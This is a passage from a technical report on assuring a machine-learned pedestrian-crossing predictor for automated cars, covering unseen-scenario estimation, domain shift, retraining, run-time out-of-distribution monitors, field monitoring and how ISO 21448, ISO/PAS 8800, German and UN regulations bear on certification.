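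The method assumes that collisions are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is reasonable for a predictor that is often slightly late. The assumption may fail when the detector labels a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, because the car may then drive towards her without slowing. Thousands of slightly late reactions to other pedestrians don't show how often that happens.

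### The chance of meeting something new

The company can also use its recordings to estimate how much it has yet to see. Good-Turing estimation, which statisticians developed for estimating the probability of unseen categories, needs only a count of the types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ number of encounters.

The share of recorded encounters that are the only one of their type is a good estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type. This is because that share is also the probability that an encounter picked at random from the recordings has a type that appears nowhere else in them.

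Suppose the company sorts 10,000 recorded crossings by the person's age group, movement, luggage and surroundings, and 40 types occur only once. The chance that the next crossing is of a new type is then about 40/10,000, or 0.004. This estimate doesn't show whether the new types are hazardous. If the predictor missed every crosser of a new type, its overall miss rate would be at least about 0.004, which is 20 times the limit of 0.0002. To stay within the limit, it would have to catch at least 95% of these crossers, even if it never missed anyone else.

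The estimate depends on how the company defines a type. If "a person crosses" is the only type, nothing new can appear and the estimate is zero. If any difference in clothing, light or gait makes a new type, every crossing is new and the estimate is 100%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 1,533 short recordings into 14 types by activity, such as walking. Adding the sensor's tilt made 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. They also extend the idea to types with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in types that had appeared fewer than five times, and the figure was similar for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. Neither dataset concerns driving, but street scenes can vary in at least as many ways.

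A sensible definition would therefore treat two crossings as different only if the difference might change the predictor's output. The company should choose the definition before counting, and should also report the results under a coarser and a finer definition.

The estimate also has to count pedestrians instead of video windows. If each pedestrian's track yields five overlapping windows, every observed type appears at least five times. No type then appears exactly once, so the estimate falls to zero even if many types have not been observed.

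### Known to the developer, familiar to the model

In ISO 21448, a known scenario is one the developer has identified. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that this depends on whose database is meant, since a manufacturer and a testing authority may each have their own. For a learned predictor, "known" can also mean familiar to the model.

| | Many similar training examples | Few or none |
|---|---|---|
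| **On the developer's list** | An adult walks to a marked crossing in daylight | A person crosses under an umbrella |
| **Not on the list** | A common way of stepping off the kerb that nobody has described | A street performer crosses on stilts |

The two senses are closer together in conventional software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that instructions largely determine what a conventional algorithm does, whereas data largely determine what a learned component does. An engineer who thinks of a scenario can write a rule for it in conventional software. But adding "umbrella" to the list of a learned predictor's triggering conditions changes nothing in the car until someone changes the training data or adds another safeguard.

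Scenarios in the top right cell are a danger in reviews because they look as though somebody has dealt with them. The bottom left cell is why a predictor can cope with many situations that no engineer has considered. But familiarity doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. The PIE recordings include crossings in front of a turning car, for example, yet the models that Azarmi and colleagues tested still missed most of them.

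For each scenario on its list, the company can record the number of independent training examples and how often the predictor misses them. To look for unlisted scenarios, it can have people inspect the test pedestrians who differ most from the training examples in the model's internal features. This would find some unfamiliar scenes, but it can miss an unusual scene if the model represents it as an ordinary one.

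### When the road differs from the test

Both the distance formula and Good-Turing estimation assume that the company's sample comes from the traffic its cars will meet. This assumption can be false even when the test is long. Suppose the company drives 30 million km without an event, but only 2% of that distance is in rain. Those 600,000 km support a limit of one event per 200,000 km in rain. If its customers drive 20% of their distance in rain, the company cannot rule out one event in rain per million km of total driving, which is ten times the accepted rate.

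The company can compare its test drives with outside records of the conditions its customers will meet. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a framework that checks recorded driving against maps, weather records, traffic counts and accident databases. This can reveal a shortage of rain or night driving, but not of anything that nobody records. Older records can also miss changes in traffic, such as a new kind of scooter.

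If conditions improve, some old evidence remains useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of all scenarios, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. Then 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether the car is as safe in summer.

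The Toronto company, by contrast, tested in June and wants to drive in November, so it has no good reason to believe that the new conditions are at least as safe. The same applies to a city with different crossing customs.

### When the model changes

The company will probably retrain its predictor after finding new misses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a model that has learned to recognise umbrellas may start to miss people with pushchairs. The 30 million km driven with the old version don't rule this out.

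The usual response is a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that every new version has to pass. It can include staged crossings, simulated scenarios and recorded drives. Betschinske and colleagues report that replaying recorded drives through new software is common in the industry and can replace a new road test, provided that only the software has changed and the company has validated the replay. Replacing the camera, or even moving it, changes the input and makes the recordings less relevant.

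Replay has another weakness for a crossing predictor, because the old version controlled the car's speed in the recordings. If the new version would have made the car brake earlier, the later frames don't show what the car would have encountered. The company can still use replay to compare the two versions' first predictions for each pedestrian and have people review every case in which the decision changed.

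The company should report corrected and newly introduced misses separately. A model version that corrects 12 misses and introduces 3 has fewer misses overall, but the 3 new ones may all involve people in wheelchairs. If the company trains the model on a newly discovered scenario, it needs new recordings of similar crossings for the final test.

A regression suite contains only scenarios the company already has, so it provides limited evidence about unknown ones. The company can argue that the new version resembles the old one and is probably no worse in those unknown scenarios. Zhao and colleagues calculated how strongly such an argument supports the new version's safety. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

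| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the assessor started out 90% confident that the old version met a much stricter goal and has no equally strong belief about the new one.

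To justify 99%, the company would need to know how often its earlier retrained versions did worse than their predecessors on fresh data. If it has retrained 20 times and the new version was never worse, the true frequency could still be as high as 14% under the zero-failure formula.

The company has a stronger case if it limits the change, which it could do by leaving most of the network as it was or keeping an independent emergency brake unchanged. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a safety system like this brake makes the whole car much safer than its learned parts alone, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while those parts change. They call this a first approximation, because retraining also changes which errors the safety system has to catch. A brake that reliably stopped the car for the pedestrians the old version missed may be less effective for those the new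 version misses, for instance if they step out closer to the car.

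## Limiting the harm from mispredictions on the road

The predictor will still miss some crossings, however well the company tests it. Clause 8 of ISO 21448 covers changes to the car and its permitted uses that make these misses less likely to injure anyone.

### What Clause 8 allows

The 2022 edition has headings for four kinds of measure. ISO (2019) gives examples of each in the earlier edition.

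| Measure | Example from the 2019 edition | For the Toronto predictor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify the system | Use a different type of sensor | Retrain on umbrellas, add radar, detect drops on the lens | Targets only problems the company has found |
| Restrict the function | When low sun blinds the camera, continue on radar with restricted authority | Switch off in heavy rain, drive slowly near pedestrians | The car must recognise the condition |
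| Hand over authority | Improve the warnings to the driver | Ask the driver to take over before heavy rain sets in | The driver needs time |
| Address misuse | Warn a driver who lets go of the wheel | Refuse to switch on in heavy rain | Targets only misuse the company has foreseen |

A handover can't correct a single missed crossing, because the predictor predicts one to two seconds ahead, which is too little time for a driver who has been looking away to take over. The 2019 text also requires the transition to be controllable. Without a fallback driver, the system has to reach what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the risk when the car can't complete its trip, such as being stopped at the side of the road.

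Restrictions also need enforcement. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a human pilot is expected to stay out of extreme weather, whereas an autonomous vehicle must by default enforce such limits itself. A rule in the manual against driving in heavy rain has little effect unless the car can measure how heavily it is raining.

### Driving so that a miss does less harm

A lower speed helps even if nobody knows why the predictor fails. Assume that the brakes respond after half a second and then slow the car by 7 m/s², the deceleration in the blocked-lane example from BMW's framework. The stopping distance is

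distance = speed × 0.5 s + speed² ÷ (2 × 7 m/s²),

or about 21 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 30 km/h. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits them at about 32 km/h.

The planner can also slow the car early when the predicted crossing probability is high, but it should not rely on a low probability alone to pass a person at a speed from which the car couldn't stop. Under a strict version of this rule, the car would have to pass everyone at the kerb at 20 km/h so that it could stop for anyone who stepped out 5 metres ahead. A milder version allows a higher speed if something else, such as a railing between the pavement and the road, supports the prediction that the person won't cross.

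BMW's framework handles safety outside the planner that provides a comfortable ride. Separate radar, camera and LiDAR channels each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance, and the car makes an emergency stop if two of the three send a stop request. A crossing predictor would be part of the comfort planner, so failing to predict a crossing would often lead to hard braking instead of a collision.

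Combining detection channels works best if they fail independently. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three channels fail to detect a vehicle in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 track runs. Their formula, (failures + 1) ÷ (runs + 2), gives failure probabilities of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, although the values they print are ten times smaller, apparently by mistake. If the failures were independent, at least two channels would fail together in about 1 of 90,000 runs. But a van can hide a child from all three channels. If this happened in 1 of 10,000 encounters, it would account for most of the joint failures.

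A planner can also use the uncertainty in a forecast. In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) start from a probability distribution over the pedestrian's position at each future moment. If the expected paths of the car and the pedestrian lead to a collision, their planner generates several braking and steering manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. They tested the system in a real car and report that considering uncertainty made it safer, and that steering can avoid some collisions that braking can't. However, the planner compares manoeuvres only when it predicts a collision, so a confident forecast that a person will stay on the kerb delays the comparison until the person moves.

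Cautious driving can change how pedestrians behave. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes it as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the car's policy depends on a forecast of people's behaviour, which in turn depends on the policy. If the company's cars start slowing for everyone near the kerb, more people may step out in front of them. The company therefore has to measure the miss rate again with the new planner.

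### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Driving cautiously all the time makes journeys slow, so the company may prefer a run-time monitor that slows the car only when the predictor is likely to be wrong. One kind of monitor measures how far an input is from the training data.

1. The company runs the training pedestrians through the model and records their features, the numbers in one of its last layers.
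2. It calculates the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together.
3. For a new pedestrian with features *z*, the car calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ).
4. If *D*² is above a threshold, the system abstains. The planner then ignores the crossing probability and treats the person as a possible crosser.

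The covariance matrix makes the distance sensitive to unusual combinations of feature values. If two features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a pedestrian with values of 2 and 2 has a squared distance of about 4. A pedestrian with values of 2 and −2 has a squared distance of 80, because hardly any pedestrians in the training data combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other.

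Another kind of monitor compares several models. The company trains, say, five copies from different random starting points, and the monitor flags a pedestrian if their crossing probabilities differ widely. The copies tend to agree where they had many training examples and to disagree where they had few. But *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that hidden road users may cause no disagreement if the visible scene is simple. Five copies trained on Toronto video could all treat a street as empty when a child is hidden behind a van.

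Neither monitor can detect a change in crossing customs, because a pedestrian who waits at the kerb as people do in Toronto looks familiar whatever they do next.

### What abstention achieved on PSI

Ashayer and colleagues tested a distance monitor on a crossing predictor in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*. They used PSI 1.0 and PSI 2.0, two street-video datasets in which annotators judged pedestrians' intentions and explained their judgements. The best version of the monitor measured distance separately for crossers and non-crossers. The table shows the results when the system abstained on the 20% of test cases with the highest scores, with errors converted to counts per 1,000 cases.

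| | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, 80% kept | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors among the 200 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI 1.0 | 88.8% | 93.5% | 112 | 60 (54%) |
| PSI 2.0 | 70.8% | 75.2% | 292 | 94 (32%) |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as at most 0.4 percentage points, but the results table and text give 4.7 and 4.4 points, so the abstract is probably wrong. With a gain of only 0.4 points, the monitor would have caught about 23% of the errors on PSI 1.0, barely more than the 20% it would have caught by flagging 20% of cases at random. The larger gain shows that the distance does help identify errors. Even so, the car would have trusted 46% of the wrong predictions on PSI 1.0 and 68% on PSI 2.0.

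These results are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a new city, because the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases. Some of the model's inputs also come from the annotators' written descriptions, which a car on the road wouldn't have. One crowded scene had a distance score of 2,330, compared with 11 for a routine crossing, but it lacked those descriptions, which may explain much of the difference. A pedestrian standing partly behind parked cars scored 27, about the same as someone walking across a marked crossing in plain view. A condition on the company's Clause 7 list, such as partial occlusion, can therefore have little effect on the score.

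### Better detectors of shift

Researchers have reported stronger results for models that forecast the paths of road users. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) trains an extra network to predict the second half of an observed path from the first half. The car has already recorded the second half, so it can calculate the error immediately. The monitor's score is the gradient of this error, which measures how sharply the error changes with the values entering the network's last layer.

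The method was tested on recordings of vehicles that included cities and weather missing from the training data. Its AUC for telling unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones was 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method and 0.51 to 0.52 for two ensembles of five models. An AUC of 0.71 is low for a safety monitor. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a monitor that flags 5% of the familiar scenes will flag only about 19% of the unfamiliar ones.

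Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, instead collect evidence over time. Their monitor compares each forecast with what the road user then did and groups the errors into blocks. For each block it calculates *D*, the difference between the pattern of these errors and the pattern on familiar data, and updates a running total:

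new total = max(0, old total + *D* − ζ).

The constant ζ allows for ordinary variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In theory, raising this limit makes false alarms exponentially rarer, while the bound on the delay grows only linearly.

The AUC was 0.93 on highways and 0.84 in dense traffic in Beijing. At the setting that detected 95% of the shifts, the false-alarm rate was 24% on highways and 39% in Beijing. Guo and Su created the shifts artificially, by moving recorded paths about half a metre on average. They also rate areas with many pedestrians among the hardest to monitor.

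Because this method uses outcomes, it could detect a change in customs, but too late for the pedestrian whose crossing the predictor missed. The car in the running example passes about seven pedestrians per kilometre, so if the company adapted the method to count one outcome per pedestrian and kept Guo and Su's block length of 50, each block would take about seven kilometres. After detecting a change, the monitor could make cars drive more cautiously throughout a district.

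### Misses caught and needless slowdowns

To see whether a monitor brings the predictor under its limit, let *m* be the miss rate, *c* the share of misses that the monitor flags, and *s* the share of flagged misses in which slowing down removes the danger. The effective miss rate is

*m* × (1 − *c* × *s*).

If slowing down always works, *s* is 1, and the monitor has to catch at least 1 − 0.0002 ÷ *m* of the misses.

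| Crossers the predictor misses | Share of misses the monitor must catch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,500 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% |
| 12 in 100 | 99.8% |

A monitor caught 54% of all errors on PSI 1.0. If it caught the same share of misses, it would be enough only for a predictor that missed at most about one crosser in 2,300. With a predictor that missed 12% of crossers, the car would still fail to react to more than 5% of all crossers.

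A monitor helps more if the misses are concentrated in unfamiliar conditions. In the earlier example of a mixture, the predictor missed 0.01% of crossers in familiar conditions and 5% in the 1% of encounters that were unfamiliar. With a monitor that flags a share *c* of the unfamiliar crossers, including those the predictor would miss, the overall miss rate becomes

0.000099 + 0.0005 × (1 − *c*),

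which meets the limit once *c* reaches 80%. If a wet November raises the share of unfamiliar encounters to 10%, *c* has to reach 98%.

The monitor will also flag people in familiar conditions. With 7% of pedestrians crossing, the car passes about 6.6 non-crossers per kilometre, and it slows needlessly for each one the monitor flags. The table assumes that 1% of encounters are unfamiliar and that the monitor flags 80% of those.

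| Familiar encounters flagged | One needless slowdown every |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.4 km |
| 5% | 2.6 km |
| 20% | 730 m |
| 52% | 290 m |

The last row corresponds to a detector with an AUC of 0.71, again assuming normally distributed scores. Passengers might accept a slight slowdown every few kilometres, but probably not one every 290 metres.

These slowdowns have to be gentle because the running example allows only one unnecessary hard braking event per 1,000 km. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 31 metres, and stopping from there takes another 9. The monitor therefore has to flag a person when the car is still about 40 metres from where they step out, and at that distance they appear small in the camera image.

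### Testing the monitor

The company needs the monitor most in conditions it hasn't recorded, where it can't measure how many misses the monitor catches. It can get some indication by leaving out one kind of shift at a time. For example, it could design the monitor and choose its threshold using rain and darkness, test it on snow, and then repeat with a different condition left out. Each kind of shift then counts as one independent test, so a monitor that passed on all five kinds tested could still fail on up to 45% of kinds at 95% confidence, even if the company had picked the five at random.

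The monitor's threshold also has to work in the new condition. Patel and Jung's rain results showed that good separation alone doesn't guarantee this.

Measuring the monitor's catch rate within one condition also requires a sample of the predictor's misses in that condition. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 80% of misses, the company needs at least 14 misses, all of them caught. If the predictor misses 5% of crossers in that condition, collecting 14 misses takes about 280 crossers. To show a catch rate of at least 98%, the company needs 149 misses, again all caught, which takes about 3,000 crossers.

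*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that monitors can also fail through outdated information, interrupted service or too many alerts. For each monitored condition, it recommends specifying the assumption, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the event. To test the assumption that the lens is clear, for example, a monitor could check the image for water drops ten times a second. If drops covered more than 5% of the image, the car would start slowing to 30 km/h within one second, and the fleet's safety team would review the event. The company also has to specify what the car does if the monitor stops working.

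### Monitoring after release

Betschinske and colleagues summarise Clause 13 as requiring the developer to define a process for monitoring the function in the field. *The Operation Phase as the Currently Underestimated Phase* (2023) notes that EU and German rules for automated vehicles also call for continuous field surveillance.

The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, *Monitoring RAS operation*, suggests choosing what to monitor based on the assumptions in the safety case. For the Toronto predictor, these assumptions might include the following.

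| Assumption | What to record |
|---|---|
| The car meets one crosser every 2 km | Crossers per kilometre, by city and season |
| The predictor misses at most one crosser in 5,000 | Every case in which a person enters the road after a low crossing probability |
| One miss in 1,000 injures somebody | Injuries, near misses and the car's speed in each |
| Unfamiliar encounters make up 1% of the total | The share of pedestrians the monitor flags each week |

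Each recording should include the software version, the predicted probabilities, the monitor's score and several seconds of sensor data from before and after the event. People the detector misses get no crossing probability, so the company should also save cases of hard braking and driver intervention, along with a random sample of ordinary driving. Trends can be informative even if no single event is a failure. For example, if the share of flagged pedestrians rises from 5% to 8% in a month, the inputs have probably changed.

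A single event can be enough to add a triggering condition to the Clause 7 list. For example, a car might brake hard in December for a man carrying a Christmas tree across the road, after the predicted probability that he would cross had stayed at 0.04.

1. The safety team checks the recording to confirm that the predictor made the error, not the detector or the planner.
2. It searches the fleet's recordings for other people carrying large objects and counts how many of their crossings the predictor missed.
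3. It films an actor crossing with and without a tree. If the tree lowers the crossing probability, carrying a large object becomes a potential triggering condition.
4. It works out whether the error can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the car. If so, the team drops the word "potential", and the scenario moves from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous).
5. The company returns to Clause 8. It might make all its cars slow down near people with large objects while it retrains the predictor and tests the new version.

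Such an error can go unnoticed for a long time. If one in 100,000 pedestrians who cross the road carries a tree, and the predictor misses every one, a miss happens on average once every 200,000 km. The fleet then has to drive about 600,000 km for a 95% chance of at least one miss. The table is based on each car driving 10,000 km a year with the function switched on.

| Misses that reach the company | Distance for a 95% chance of one report | 1,000 cars | 100,000 cars |
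|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600,000 km | 3 weeks | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100, such as those with hard braking | 60 million km | 6 years | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000, those with an injury | 600 million km | 60 years | 7 months |

A larger fleet reveals the error sooner but also exposes more people to it. With 100,000 cars, the error would injure about five people a year until the company fixed it. Errors triggered by things that appear for only a few weeks each year, such as Christmas trees, can take longer to show up.

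The error adds only 0.00001 to the miss rate, or 5% of the limit, so the fleet's average would hardly change. But the 2019 text also doesn't allow a company to accept a scenario for being rare across the fleet if it is systematically hazardous for a specific vehicle. It gives the example of a structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake too hard. A car that passes a Christmas tree seller every evening could likewise encounter the error repeatedly, so the company should also group its field events by place and by vehicle.

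## Judging whether the safety case certifies the predictor

After the company finishes its tests and plans its monitoring, it writes a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. An outside reviewer then decides whether to accept it. Saying the reviewer "certified" the predictor could mean any of three things.

| Meaning | What the reviewer checks | What acceptance means for the Toronto predictor |
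|---|---|---|
| Conformity of a process | Whether the company carried out and documented the standard's activities | The company searched methodically for conditions such as umbrellas |
| Approval of a vehicle type | Whether the whole car meets the legal requirements | The authority allows the car, with this predictor in it, on certain roads |
| A warranted claim about a component | Whether the evidence supports a stated error rate for a stated population | The predictor misses at most one crosser in 5,000 in the new city, with 95% confidence |

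ISO 21448 provides an argument framework and guidance for whole-vehicle functions. An auditor can check a company's process against it, and an approval authority can use the resulting documents. The standard gives much less support to a claim about one component because, as Putze and colleagues observed, its clauses on risk don't require anyone to state a number. A company could conform to the standard with a predictor that misses one in ten pedestrians who cross, if it documented the problem and argued that the rest of the car compensates for the misses.

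### How the law uses the standard

Lawmakers use ISO 21448 mainly to set how well the work must be done. Annex 4 of United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains special requirements for functional and operational safety, and its assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 version of the standard. These assessors should be able to tell whether a company searched properly for triggering conditions, but they may not notice that the company counted five video windows of one pedestrian as five trials.

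Germany gives the standard more weight in its ordinance on driverless vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022). A manufacturer must identify hazardous scenarios and assess their risk by a state-of-the-art method, and following ISO/PAS 21448:2019 counts as meeting that requirement. The ordinance was amended in May 2026 but still cites the 2019 text, which ISO intended for driver assistance and has since withdrawn.

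This presumption covers only the method. The ordinance also contains requirements that bear directly on a crossing predictor:

- The car must assess how other road users are behaving and predict what they will do next.
- The manufacturer must use statistics from validation drives or other recordings to show that its set of scenarios is complete enough.
- It must test every hazardous scenario it has identified, at least in simulation, with at least three combinations of parameters.
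- Its test cases must be suitable for showing that the car is safer than cars with human drivers.

Even if the three combinations were random trials, passing all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. The ordinance also adapts a pass criterion from a UN rule on emergency braking, which covers pedestrians who cross at up to 7 km/h. The running child on the company's Clause 7 list moves at about 14 km/h, so a car could meet this criterion without being tested with a child running that fast. The general duty to avoid collisions still applies.

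A driverless car needs two approvals in Germany. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, approves the vehicle, and another authority approves the area where it will operate. The second authority must find that the car can handle the driving task there and doesn't endanger people substantially more than ordinary local traffic does. Approval by area suits a predictor whose errors depend on the place, but the authority judges the car's ability from the vehicle permit, and its criteria for the area don't include a new test of the predictor on local pedestrians.

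### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for two texts that share a technical foundation for regulating automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ legally. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement through which countries such as Japan, South Korea and the EU members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States, China and Canada, can choose to turn into national law.

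Regulation 185 is not yet in force in December 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected it to take effect within about a month. In its treaty notification of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. The EU has its own type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

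Under the new UN rules, a car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, and its manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, and a process for monitoring its cars and reporting on them. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation. A proposed passage for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers explain how they determined the level of a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better than the others.

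Japan and France both belong to the group of countries that will recognise each other's approvals. Under this mutual recognition, an approval granted in Japan can be legally valid in France even if nobody has tested the predictor on French pedestrians. Pelé and colleagues found that pedestrians cross against the light far more often in Strasbourg than in Nagoya. Under the proposed guidance, manufacturers should account for such national differences, so a reviewer should check that the safety case covers Strasbourg before relying on the approval there.

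Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. Papers from October 2026 on GlobalAutoRegs include three proposals or discussions that would affect a crossing predictor.

- The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered approving a driving system separately from the car that carries it. Suppliers could then avoid repeated assessments for different vehicles, but the approval would still cover a complete driving system, of which the predictor is one part.
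- Japan proposed a study of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a car may have no separate crossing predictor to which anyone could apply an error limit.
- The Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would avoid the need to re-approve model updates. Because old test results don't automatically hold for a retrained model, the company's own process would have to catch any new misses.

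The United Kingdom found that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the advocacy director of the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules as the start of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, starts from the safety requirements that vehicle-level analysis has assigned to an AI system. It covers how to refine those requirements, specify and check the data, test the model and argue that the result is good enough. It also covers safety-related properties of AI, such as robustness to input disturbances and the ability to generalise beyond the training examples.

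Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a learned component that finds stop signs in camera images. The British standards body BSI published the example, which derives a requirement in four steps:

1. The vehicle-level analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles.
2. The number of signs the car expects to meet in that distance turns this into an acceptable probability of missing any one sign.
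3. The system architect works out how many frames with a detection the car needs, and how far from the sign it needs them, to stop without braking too hard.
4. The component must then correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

The last step can undo the first three. Suppose 20 signs each appear in 50 frames. A detector that finds 19 of them in every frame and never finds the twentieth meets the 95% requirement exactly, but the car misses one sign in 20. The crossing predictor's limit avoids this problem because it is set per pedestrian rather than per frame.

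A second requirement in the example is that the component shall not detect a nonexistent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must be right in more than 99% of frames without a sign, or that it must not be more than 99% confident in a false detection. Even under the first reading, a component that processes 30 frames a second could produce up to 18 false detections a minute. Safety would then depend on how well the rest of the car filters them out.

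For a predictor that faces domain shift, the most useful part of ISO/PAS 8800 is its reporting requirement. The developer defines the component's input space, including its intended environment and image format. If the component meets its requirements in only part of that space, the developer has to tell the team responsible for the surrounding system. The Toronto company's report might look like the following example, which uses invented results.

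| Part of the input space | Result against the limit | Response at vehicle level |
|---|---|---|
| Dry weather, daylight | Met | The planner uses the crossing probability |
| Rain, daylight | Not determined | The car drives more slowly near pedestrians |
| Rain at night | Not met | The function switches off |
| Marked crossings in the new city | Not met | The car treats everyone at the kerb as a possible crosser |

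The last row shows a problem with defining the space by what the camera receives, because a difference in crossing customs may not be visible in the image. The company has to include the city in the definition, or a good result from Toronto will seem to cover the new city too. The company also can't report a failure in a part of the space it never thought to separate from the rest.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

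Reviewers can practise on SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system whose software, data and safety case are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Swedish researchers and companies built it. SMIRK is meant to help a driver on rural roads. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, the car brakes with full force.

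SMIRK recognises people who are already on a collision course and doesn't forecast what someone at the kerb will do. Its error rates therefore don't apply to a crossing predictor, but similar questions arise in both safety cases. SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring learned components, which has six stages and requires 34 documents and other items of evidence.

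The top-level claim is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard analysis identified two ways to violate it, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. Borg and colleagues then set limits for the network, including these:

- It must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
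- In 99% of sequences of five images, which last half a second, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.
- It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images.

The 93% comes from an example in York's guidance, and most of the other requirements are adapted from an earlier study of pedestrian detection. Borg and colleagues checked the accuracy figure empirically for their system, but they didn't derive it from an accepted number of injuries. The hazard analysis also rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. That reason doesn't apply to a car without a driver, so a company can't carry over the 7% to such a car even if it uses the same network.

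SMIRK's input monitor, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, rejects a detection if the image is too unlike the training data, and the system then doesn't brake. This is meant to prevent needless braking, for example when the network mistakes an animal or a traffic cone for a person. But a woman under a large umbrella may also look unfamiliar, and if the monitor rejected that detection, the system wouldn't brake for a pedestrian it had correctly detected. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs may be sensible for SMIRK, because a driver is behind the wheel. A driverless car with a crossing predictor needs to slow down when the input looks unfamiliar.

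The table shows what each stage of the argument assumes about the conditions of use.

| Stage | Main evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A hazard workshop with all the partner organisations | A driver is watching and can brake |
| Requirements | A formal inspection of the system requirements | Limits adapted from earlier work suit these roads |
| Data | A formal inspection of the data specification, and synthetic images | Simulated people and objects look like those the camera will meet |
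| Training | Results on internal test images | The test images resemble those in use |
| Verification | Results on images that had no influence on training | Images from the same simulator resemble those in use |
| Deployment | Tests of the complete system in the simulator | The simulator reproduces the sensors, the car and the way people move |

Four of the six stages depend on test data that resemble the conditions of use. SMIRK's test data almost certainly do, because it runs only in the simulator that also produced its training and test images. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. If it were used on a real country road, the verification stage would have tested it on data from the same source as its training data, and the domain would then have changed. The data, training, verification and deployment stages would all need new evidence.

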